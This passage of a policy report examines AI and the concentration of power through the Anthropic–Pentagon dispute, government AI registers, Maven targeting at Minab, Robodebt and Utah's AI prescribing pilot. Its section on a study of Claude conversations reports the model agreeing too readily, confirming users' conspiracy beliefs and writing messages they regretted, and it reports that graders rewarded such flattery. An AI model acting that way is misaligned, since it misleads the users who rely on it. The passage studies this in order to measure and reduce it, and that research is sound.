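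There isn't much evidence yet about compliance. The leading developers have published frameworks and continue to publish system cards, some hundreds of pages long. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had complied. The group could make the accusation only because the framework and the model's system card were public. Nobody outside government can check the confidential summaries in the same way.

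California's first official report on incidents is due in January 2027, according to an analysis for the California Legislature, and it will contain only anonymised and aggregated information. The laws may not last, because President Trump ordered the Justice Department in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws in court, and his administration wants Congress to replace them with a national standard.

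### Public registers of government AI

American agencies must publish an inventory of their AI uses every year. The 2025 inventories listed more than 3,000 uses, up from about 1,700 in the first version of the 2024 inventories. Generative AI uses grew fastest. The Government Accountability Office found that 11 agencies had 32 of them in 2023 and 282 in 2024.

The lists are not very reliable. When the same auditors checked 20 agencies' inventories in 2023, they found incomplete or inaccurate entries in 15. Britain has had more trouble getting departments to file anything. Its government made algorithmic transparency records compulsory for departments in February 2024, but Parliament's Public Accounts Committee found only 33 records on the public register in January 2025.

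Even a complete inventory would leave out the uses that matter most for power grabs, such as AI that commands weapons, identifies opponents or reads their messages. The American rules exempt the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies from listing individual uses, and other agencies can leave out national security systems. Britain's intelligence agencies are outside its scheme, and departments can withhold information on security grounds. Governments have reasons to keep the details secret, since an enemy could use them, but legislators with security clearance could read a classified inventory.

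Police and immigration work is the important exception. The Department of Homeland Security's 2025 inventory named the supplier of Mobile Fortify, a face-recognition app that immigration officers use on people they stop, and listed a Palantir tool that summarises tips from the public. Both tools could help a government pursue its opponents, so registers that disclose them are of some use against a slow power grab by an elected leader.

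The inventories are a poor measure of gradual disempowerment because they count AI uses without recording how much judgement each one hands to AI. A chatbot given to 50,000 employees adds one entry, as does a program that rejects benefit claims. The American "high-impact" label comes closer, since agencies must apply it to any use whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. If agencies also published how many such decisions they made, and how often an official overruled the system, the inventories would show how much of the state's judgement had moved to AI.

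### How Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out

In 2026, Anthropic and the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, fought openly over two uses that the American inventories don't cover, autonomous weapons and military surveillance. According to the undisputed facts in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic had a top-secret clearance and a contract worth up to $200 million. Its terms for the department already allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

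In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in emails that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons. He also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law does not address. For example, American agencies can buy personal data from commercial brokers without a warrant, and AI could combine it into a profile of almost anyone.

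Secretary of War Pete Hegseth and his officials thought the government should make these decisions. In January 2026 he ordered that every AI contract include "any lawful use" wording. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, said that Anthropic had told the department to call the company in real time if it needed an exception. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's part in a military operation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes press accounts, which Anthropic gave the court, that this was the raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Amodei told the department that Anthropic had no objection to that use of Claude.

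On 24 February, Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable. He then gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. He said that if it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without restrictions. These threats were inconsistent because they treated Claude as both too dangerous to use and too important to lose.

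Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology and accused it of trying to make the department "obey their Terms of Service instead of our Constitution". Hegseth then announced the designation and forbade military contractors to do any business with Anthropic. He wrote that the company wanted "veto power over the operational decisions" of the armed forces. He signed formal designations under two different laws on 3 March. The following morning, Michael emailed Amodei a new draft contract and wrote that they were "very close here".

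### Two laws and two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March, because only the federal appeals court in Washington could review one of the designations.

| Date in 2026 | Court | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| March | District court, San Francisco | Suspended Trump's order, Hegseth's ban on contractors and one designation |
| 8 April | Appeals court, Washington | Left the other designation in force while it heard the case |
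| 27 August | District court, San Francisco | Ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims |
| 25 September | Appeals court, Washington | Upheld the other designation by two votes to one |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism. The law at issue concerns adversaries who might sabotage a system. The department first warned that Anthropic could disable Claude during an operation, but later stopped relying on that claim. It also did not answer Anthropic's evidence that the company could not access a deployed model. Lin noted that officials were still discussing work with Anthropic on its newer model, Mythos, which made little sense if they feared sabotage. She also wrote that the department was free to choose another supplier.

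The law in the Washington case is broader. It covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to "deny" its function, and the majority held that good intentions make no difference. Even if Anthropic has no kill switch, it shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and the department would need new versions. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas on the danger of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during operations. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law covers deception and subversion, not a contractor's honest enforcement of restrictions it has openly stated.

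Lin's ruling gives the more convincing account of what happened, because the department's claims changed and its officials kept negotiating with the company they were treating as a saboteur. But the Washington majority was right that training gives a developer influence over what an army's AI will do. Supporters of law-following AI want developers to use that influence. If a trained refusal can count as manipulation, a developer that teaches its models to refuse unlawful orders could also be labeled a supply-chain risk. Congress could prevent this by specifying in law that openly declared safeguards don't count as manipulation.

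The appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law, so each ruling stands for now. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026), Morse expects the full court to agree because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in November. The department has stopped using Anthropic's products.

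### Whether a supplier can check a government

Hegseth could avoid Anthropic's terms by buying from someone else. Forethought had hoped that suppliers' terms would stay in force under an ambitious leader, because a government cannot rewrite them by itself. Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had many other vendors and that none of them had ever raised such concerns. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the break. Amodei told his staff that the safety layer in that deal was "safety theater", according to a leaked memo.

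The terms were also weak while they lasted. According to Lin's order, Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not see how the department used Claude. An official who ignored them would have faced a claim for breach of contract only if Anthropic found out. Forethought cites this lack of visibility as one reason it thinks companies are badly placed to police governments.

Refusing was expensive. Anthropic estimated, in evidence the government did not rebut, that the full measures would cut its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients by 50–100%, and its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. When the appeals court declined to suspend one designation in April, it described the harm as a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company". A smaller company might not have survived, and its investors would probably have made it give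 in. Henderson warned that any replacement for Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

Yet the refusal revealed to the public what the department wanted, which no register or disclosure law had done. Forethought reports that the dispute has put autonomous weapons and surveillance on Congress's agenda. Retired military officers, 149 former judges, and employees of OpenAI and Google acting in a personal capacity filed briefs supporting Anthropic, according to the court docket.

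The employees' brief suggests a way to strengthen the check. A government can replace one supplier, but it would struggle if the people who build all the best models refused the same uses. Forethought proposes that AI researchers individually pledge not to support certain uses and back their pledges with boycotts. Its model is the Federation of American Scientists, which Manhattan Project veterans founded in 1945 and which supported civilian control of atomic energy. The pledges and boycotts would work only while companies need those researchers, and AI already does a growing share of their work.

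Hegseth raised the democratic objection that elected leaders, not technology executives, should decide how the armed forces fight. Thayer (2026) makes a more practical argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*. He accepts that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but argues that a supplier creates uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful military uses of a system the armed forces depend on. This is a strong argument against letting a company approve operations one by one, but a much weaker one against fixed limits that both sides accept before signing, since the department can plan around them or buy elsewhere.

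"All lawful uses" has the same gap as law-following AI, since an aspiring autocrat may be able to change the law or have loyal lawyers reinterpret it. Anthropic's terms would at least have made such a person find a new supplier in public, which would help warn people of a power grab but do little to prevent one. The terms do almost nothing about gradual disempowerment, because neither restriction would stop a ministry from replacing its staff with Claude.

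### What Congress can see and use

Congress was supposed to be a check in the Anthropic dispute. The law in the San Francisco case requires the secretary to tell congressional committees why a company is a risk and why milder measures would not work. Hegseth's letters to the committees did not mention any milder measures that the department had considered. The committees had months to question the letters but did not ask for more, and it took a lawsuit to correct the notice. Lin ruled that the committees' silence did not excuse the omission, because nobody could know what a properly informed Congress would have done.

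Congress itself uses fairly ordinary AI products. In September 2025 the House announced a trial of Microsoft's Copilot for up to 6,000 staff, and in March 2026 the Senate approved Copilot, ChatGPT and Google's Gemini for official work. These products help with drafting and research, but they don't give Congress access to the unreleased models or classified systems it would need to examine.

Congress's access to AI also depends partly on the executive branch. In August 2025 the General Services Administration, which buys for the government, agreed with Anthropic to provide Claude to all three branches. When Trump ordered agencies to drop Anthropic, the agency immediately suspended the company's models on the government's shared AI platform. A legislature that wants to use AI to oversee the president should not rely on an agency that answers to the president to buy it.

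The executive's head start of up to 30 days with frontier models widens the gap between it and Congress. If developers released a better model every two months, officials with early access could be one model ahead of Congress half the time. A month may not matter much for drafting speeches, but it could matter a great deal for finding weaknesses in computer systems. Early access also has the benefit of letting officials examine a model that its developer might otherwise keep to itself. Giving a bipartisan committee's technical staff access on the same day would keep most of that benefit and close the gap.

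Recent defence acts mostly require the Pentagon to report to Congress. The act for 2024 obliges the defence secretary to report any change to the directive on autonomous weapons within 30 days. The act for 2025 requires yearly reports until 2029 on the approval and deployment of such weapons. The act for 2026 set up a committee to study artificial general intelligence, which must report to Congress by the end of January 2027. A secretary could still rescind the directive, but would have to tell Congress. None of these provisions limits how many autonomous weapons one person may command, which is the rule that would matter most in a coup. Congress was still working on the next defence bill in early December 2026.

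### The measurements nobody requires

None of these laws or registers measures the loss of human influence across a whole society. California's definition of catastrophic risk is based on casualties and damage. Developers who sign the EU's code must also consider harmful manipulation and risks to society as a whole. But each developer assesses only its own models, and gradual disempowerment could come from thousands of individually harmless uses of many different models.

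The US Census Bureau regularly asks businesses whether they use AI, but not whether they have handed decisions over to it. A firm that uses AI to correct spelling and a firm that lets it set prices and choose staff can both answer yes. The Bureau could easily add a follow-up question about which decisions go ahead without a person's approval.

Since March 2025, New York's form for announcing mass layoffs has asked employers whether automation or AI was one of the reasons. Hundreds of companies filed the form in the first few months, and none ticked the box. Some may have had nothing to report, but companies also have little reason to volunteer that they are replacing people, and they can usually name another cause truthfully. Tax and payroll records would be harder to distort than companies' own explanations. A statistics office could use them to track wages as a share of each industry's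 income and the number of people employed per million dollars of sales.

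## Human judgement where AI is already in use

The evidence on how much judgement people have handed to AI comes from particular uses, because no statistics office measures the total. Some of it describes private conversations, and some describes official decisions in which a person kept the final say. Very little of it comes from controlled comparisons, so it shows what happens more clearly than why.

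### What people hand over in conversation

The largest study of ordinary users is *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026). Two of its four authors were at Anthropic, and the other two had co-written the original paper on gradual disempowerment. *Who's in Charge?* calls a person situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions don't fit their values.

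One example is someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An AI assistant might convince this person that the forest is only scrubland, or pressure them into ranking economic needs above nature against their own values. It might also draft a public comment that misstates their position. Losing a skill does not by itself count as disempowerment, because someone who has GPS but can no longer navigate by the stars is no less able to live by their values.

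The researchers could rarely tell from a transcript what somebody truly valued, so they mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. They took 1.5 million conversations from Claude's consumer service between 12 and 19 December 2025. A small model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and Claude Opus 4.5 graded the potential in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. More than 95% of its grades were within one level of a human rater's, which is a lenient test on a four-level scale.

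| What the AI might distort | Conversations with severe potential | Conversations with signs that it had happened |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| Value judgements | Between 0.01% and 0.076% | None found |
| Actions | Between 0.01% and 0.076% | 0.018% |

Severe cases are rare, but a service with 100 million conversations a day would still have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs. The risk also varies widely by subject. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, 5% of those about society and culture, and under 1% of those about software development.

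In these conversations, Claude agreed too readily more often than it invented facts, which it seldom did. It told some users, for instance, that ordinary coincidences confirmed a plot against them. Users usually asked for this agreement and then built on it. Some sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had written, and regretted it at once. Most of those who had adopted false beliefs showed no regret, presumably because they still believed them.

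In a separate sample of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential received a higher share of approving ratings than average. Ratings fell well below average only when there were signs that users had acted or judged against their own values. Conversations in which a user had adopted a false belief still scored above average.

In the same sample, moderate or severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, with the sharpest rise around June 2025. That was soon after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but the rise was too gradual for the releases to explain all of it. A shift towards personal subjects doesn't fully explain it either, because the rate also rose within those subjects. However, the people who leave ratings may have changed. As models made fewer basic mistakes, complaints about mistakes would have become rarer,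 and troubled conversations would have made up a larger share of the sample.

The study can't show that AI is making people more dependent, because it covers one company's product, examines each conversation in isolation, and has no comparison group of people who took the same worries to a friend or a search engine. The randomised experiments on conspiracy theories fill part of this gap by showing that a conversation with AI can change beliefs in either direction. Sharma and colleagues found that conversations likely to distort beliefs also happen outside experiments.

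For AI reasoning tools, the ratings are the most worrying result. A company that improves its fact-checker by rewarding whatever users approve of could end up with one that flatters them. To test one of the automated graders used to train Claude, Sharma and colleagues used 360 prompts designed to draw a model into taking over a user's judgement. Choosing the responses that the grader preferred did not much change how often this happened. A tool meant to protect people's judgement should make it happen less often.

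One option is to ask users to rate the advice again a month later, when they know how it turned out. That would probably catch the regretted messages, but it would miss most of the false beliefs, so someone other than the user has to test whether a tool challenges people when it should. The results also support Davidson's fear that customers will prefer systems that flatter them.

The study bears mainly on gradual disempowerment. It predicts that people will compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI alone. If those teams win business while their work reflects their human members' values less and less, people could lose influence while keeping their jobs. The data do not test that idea. For power grabs, averages over millions of users matter less than a few conversations, such as one in which a head of state asks whether opponents are plotting and an AI answers that they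 certainly are.

### Targeting in the war on Iran

American officers made much more consequential decisions with AI in the war on Iran that began on 28 February 2026. American and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with help from the Maven Smart System, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). The White House counted more than 13,000 targets hit by American forces in the first 38 days.

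*AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes Maven, a system that the data company Palantir makes for the Pentagon. Maven combines radar signals, satellite and drone images, and intercepted communications into one picture of the battlefield. Officers can ask for a list of targets of a given type, such as missile batteries, ranked by importance. Maven then suggests which unit should strike each target and with what weapon, and an officer can approve the plan by clicking on a screen. After the strike, Maven can use the damage reports to produce a new list within minutes. Anthropic's Claude had been part of the system since late 2024 and remained in use during the first weeks of the war, despite Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon.

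On the first morning, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab and killed more than 150 people, at least 120 of them children. There is little doubt that the United States fired them. Experts found that fragments were consistent with American Tomahawk missiles, and Just Security notes that no other country in the conflict is known to use Tomahawks. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, later testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack, but the US government has not formally accepted responsibility.

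It is also fairly clear that the school was on a target list because the building had once been part of a neighbouring base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, and American databases still listed it as military. But according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), satellite images showed separate entrances by early 2016, and a play area was visible on Google Earth as early as 2017.

### What role AI played at Minab

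Accounts of AI's role have changed over time, and nearly all come from anonymous officials. In March, officials told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, which they blamed on people failing to update a database. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, published by Semafor, reports the same explanation from its sources.

Later reports made the human failure look less like an honest mistake. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), three sources told CNN in July that the Pentagon's targeting software had warned officers to recheck old intelligence, and that officers ignored the warnings for "expediency". In September, Bloomberg described an unreleased Pentagon review that reportedly blamed outdated intelligence, cuts to staff who work to prevent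 civilian harm, and reliance on Palantir's AI, according to International Business Times UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026). Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site. The Pentagon says that Maven does not select targets by itself and that human commanders make the decisions.

These accounts are compatible. People let a database go out of date, software turned an outdated entry into a proposed target, and other people approved it without the check that would have exposed the mistake. Nobody outside the investigation can tell whether the strike would have happened without AI. It could have, since a similar mistake happened without AI in 1999, when American bombers destroyed part of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after planners relied on faulty maps and databases. Maven most plausibly contributed at Minab by letting officers prepare so many strikes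 that checking each one came to seem like a delay.

The Pentagon could settle much of this by publishing its findings. Lawmakers say the investigating officer submitted a first version of the report in April, and Cooper said in May that the inquiry was nearly finished, according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). The findings were still secret in late November.

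### What the pace left for review

The number of people who reviewed targets is not public, but the time they had for each target can be estimated for different numbers of reviewers. This assumes that reviewers work 12-hour shifts, with half of them on duty at any moment, and that one person checks each target. There were 1,000 targets on the first day and an average of about 342 a day over the first 38 days.

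| Reviewers | Minutes per target on the first day | Minutes per target at the 38-day average |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.4 | 4 |
| 20 | 14 | 42 |
| 100 | 72 | 210 |

If two people have to check each target independently, every figure halves. A single commander who approved every target on the first day, without sleeping, would have had 86 seconds for each.

The first-day figures probably overstate the time pressure, because planners must have chosen many of those targets beforehand. Someone could have checked a fixed site such as a school weeks earlier. More time might not have helped reviewers who had only the outdated database information, since, as Semafor's report points out, they would have had little reason to doubt it.

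Proper checks would also have been feasible. If an analyst needed two hours to compare new and old satellite images and search public maps, checking all 13,000 targets would have taken 26,000 hours. About 57 analysts working 12 hours a day could have done that in 38 days, and 57 is a small number for the American armed forces. Speed may also have mattered less than commanders assumed. Buildings, unlike mobile missile launchers, usually don't require quick decisions. By July, according to reporting that O'Connor cites, Cooper had told Washington that the list of targets was mostly exhausted, yet the war continued.

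This weakens the argument that competition always forces people out of decisions. Keeping a meaningful check would have been a small burden, but the military seems to have skipped it, perhaps because it measured success by the number of strikes. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused speed and scale with victory.

Since the Minab strike, Central Command and Palantir have made dozens of changes to Maven, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which relays Bloomberg's reporting. The system can now flag inconsistencies in the intelligence and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian. That should help, but if CNN's sources are right, officers bypassed warnings before Minab. A warning that blocks a strike until somebody resolves it would be much stronger. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026)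 argues that grave civilian harm from a strike should also trigger a pause, along with an independent audit.

The war is mostly evidence about gradual disempowerment, since it shows a state shifting its gravest decisions towards software while officers keep formal control. It also matters for power grabs, because an officer who approves a target every few minutes based on a database entry would be unlikely to notice if a plotter added a political opponent's address to the list.

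### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme offers much firmer evidence about cause than Minab, which outsiders can study only through leaks, because a royal commission could compel Robodebt officials to testify and hand over their emails. The commission, led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, published its *Report* in July 2023. The scheme used simple arithmetic and no AI, but it put officials in a position that AI may make common.

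Australians on benefits report their earnings every fortnight because the size of each payment depends on what they earned. From 2015, the government compared those reports with annual income from tax records. When someone could not explain a mismatch, the system divided the annual figure by 26 and treated the result as their real income in each fortnight.

Suppose a woman earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, loses her job, and correctly reports no income for the 13 fortnights in which she claims benefits. Her annual income is A$13,000, which averages A$500 a fortnight. The system would count A$500 as unreported income in each of those 13 fortnights and generate a demand for repayment. The method is reliable only for people with steady incomes, which people who move on and off benefits are the least likely to have.

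Officers had previously investigated about 20,000 mismatches a year, often by asking employers for payslips. At its peak, the scheme opened about 20,000 cases a week, and recipients had to find the payslips themselves, some of them several years old. Each debt was still legally the decision of a senior official or someone acting on that official's behalf, but many debts were issued without anyone examining the evidence.

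People inside the system objected. In 2014, before the scheme began, government lawyers advised that averaging was inconsistent with the law, but the proposal that reached the Cabinet said no change in the law was needed. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, repeatedly told her superiors that the debts were wrong and wrote to the head of her department in 2017. The same year, Terry Carney, a tribunal member, ruled in several cases that averaging could not prove a debt. The department did not appeal, so his rulings stayed unpublished and applied only to the people who brought the cases. The government did not renew his appointment when it ended that September. The commission also found that officials had misled the ombudsman investigating the scheme.

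The scheme ended after a legal aid organisation took a case to the Federal Court and the government's chief legal adviser concluded that averaging was unlawful. The government stopped using averaging in November 2019. It had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people. The commission called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

The documents record who knew what, so the commission could trace the failure to decisions by ministers and senior officials who wanted savings and did not want to hear that the method was illegal. Automation made those decisions far more harmful by removing the staff whose time had limited how many people the department could pursue. This is close to gradual disempowerment, because nobody was trying to seize power and each step looked like an efficiency gain. But Robodebt also shows how little internal objections achieve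 when leaders are determined to continue, as they would be in a power grab. A court that the department did not control stopped the scheme after four years.

### A doctor's approval withdrawn in stages

Unlike Robodebt's designers, who never openly decided to do without human judgement, Utah has done so deliberately in a pilot that began on 5 October 2026. An AI system made by Nolla Health issues new prescriptions for acne without a doctor's visit, choosing from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, October 2026) describes the pilot's stages.

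| Patients | What the doctor does |
|---|---|
| First 100 | Approves every prescription before the patient receives it |
| 101 to 500 | Reviews every decision afterwards |
| After 500 | Checks a sample each week |

The doctor decides on prescriptions only in the first stage. From the 101st patient on, the doctor can discover a bad prescription but no longer prevent it.

This seems reasonable for acne cream. A mistake is usually reversible, the list of treatments limits the harm it can do, and many patients would otherwise wait for an appointment or go untreated. The pilot fits Davidson's view that people need not supervise decisions that AI makes well. The pilot is too new to show whether patients do better or worse. Without a comparison group, even good results would not show whether the doctor's early approvals helped.

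These numbers are too small to find rare problems reliably, though. If the AI made a serious mistake with one patient in 100, there would be a 37% chance that none of the first 100 patients experienced it (0.99¹⁰⁰). A mistake affecting one in 1,000 would have a 61% chance of not appearing among the first 500 (0.999⁵⁰⁰). After that, finding mistakes depends on the sample that doctors check. A doctor checking 50 prescriptions a week would take about 20 weeks on average to find a mistake that affects one in 1,000. By then, it would have affected about 20 patients if the service handled 1,000 prescriptions a week, or about 200 if it handled 10,000. The sample should therefore grow with the service, and a bad result should automatically restore the requirement for a doctor's approval.

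The acne prescription pilot matters as a precedent for gradual disempowerment, though it has no real bearing on power grabs. Utah already allows another company's AI to renew prescriptions for nearly 200 common medicines, and any agency could copy the pilot's three stages for benefit claims or parole. Good results might justify each reduction in doctors' review. But doctors who only check samples gradually get out of practice and lose bargaining power, so requiring their approval again would become harder every year.

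### What makes a decision point work

A person checking an automated system needs enough time to think, some information from outside that system, the authority to stop the process, and protection afterwards if they use that authority. If any one of these is missing, the decision can become a formality. The reviewers at Minab presumably had the authority to reject a target but lacked current information about the school. Colleen Taylor had good information about Robodebt but could not stop it.

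Reviewers' time is the easiest to regulate, because an agency can publish how many cases each reviewer handles in a day. Information is harder to regulate because people often overlook evidence that a computer has not flagged, so a second source helps only if the procedure makes reviewers look at it. That source could be a recent satellite image and a public map for a military target, or a payslip for a benefits debt.

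Authority depends largely on what happens by default after someone refuses. A leader can ignore an objection that is merely filed, as Taylor's warnings were, but has to take responsibility openly if the process stops until someone more senior overrules the objection in writing. A ruling that a method is unlawful should also halt every other case that uses it. Such a rule might have ended Robodebt in 2017.

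Protection matters most when the person giving the order is powerful. According to Egypt Independent, the Defense Intelligence Agency produced an analysis in 2025 that undercut President Trump's claims about earlier strikes on Iranian nuclear sites, and its director, General Jeffrey Kruse, lost his job soon afterwards. The same agency was responsible for the database entry on the school. There is no evidence that the dismissal affected Minab, but analysts elsewhere will have drawn conclusions about the risk of reporting unwelcome findings. Fixed terms of office would help, as would a right to appeal to an independent body against any dismissal that follows a refusal.

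Time and information cost money, so a busy institution cuts them first, and losing them is the more likely path to gradual disempowerment. Someone planning a power grab would be more interested in removing authority and protection. A law that only requires "human oversight" does not secure time, information, authority or protection.

Regulators also need a way to tell whether a check is working, and counting refusals is not enough. If an AI system is wrong in 1% of cases and its reviewers reject 1% of its recommendations, they may be catching every mistake, or they may be rejecting cases at random and catching only one mistake in 100. Airports test security staff by inserting false images of weapons into the X-ray pictures they examine and recording how many they spot. A benefits agency could similarly plant wrong recommendations, then correct them before they reached anybody.

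Armies could include unlawful orders in exercises for the same purpose. Soldiers might then mistake a real unlawful order for a drill, as Colonel Cho's lawyers say he did in Seoul. The mistake would be dangerous if they had learned to go along with drills, but useful if they had learned to pass such drills by refusing the order.
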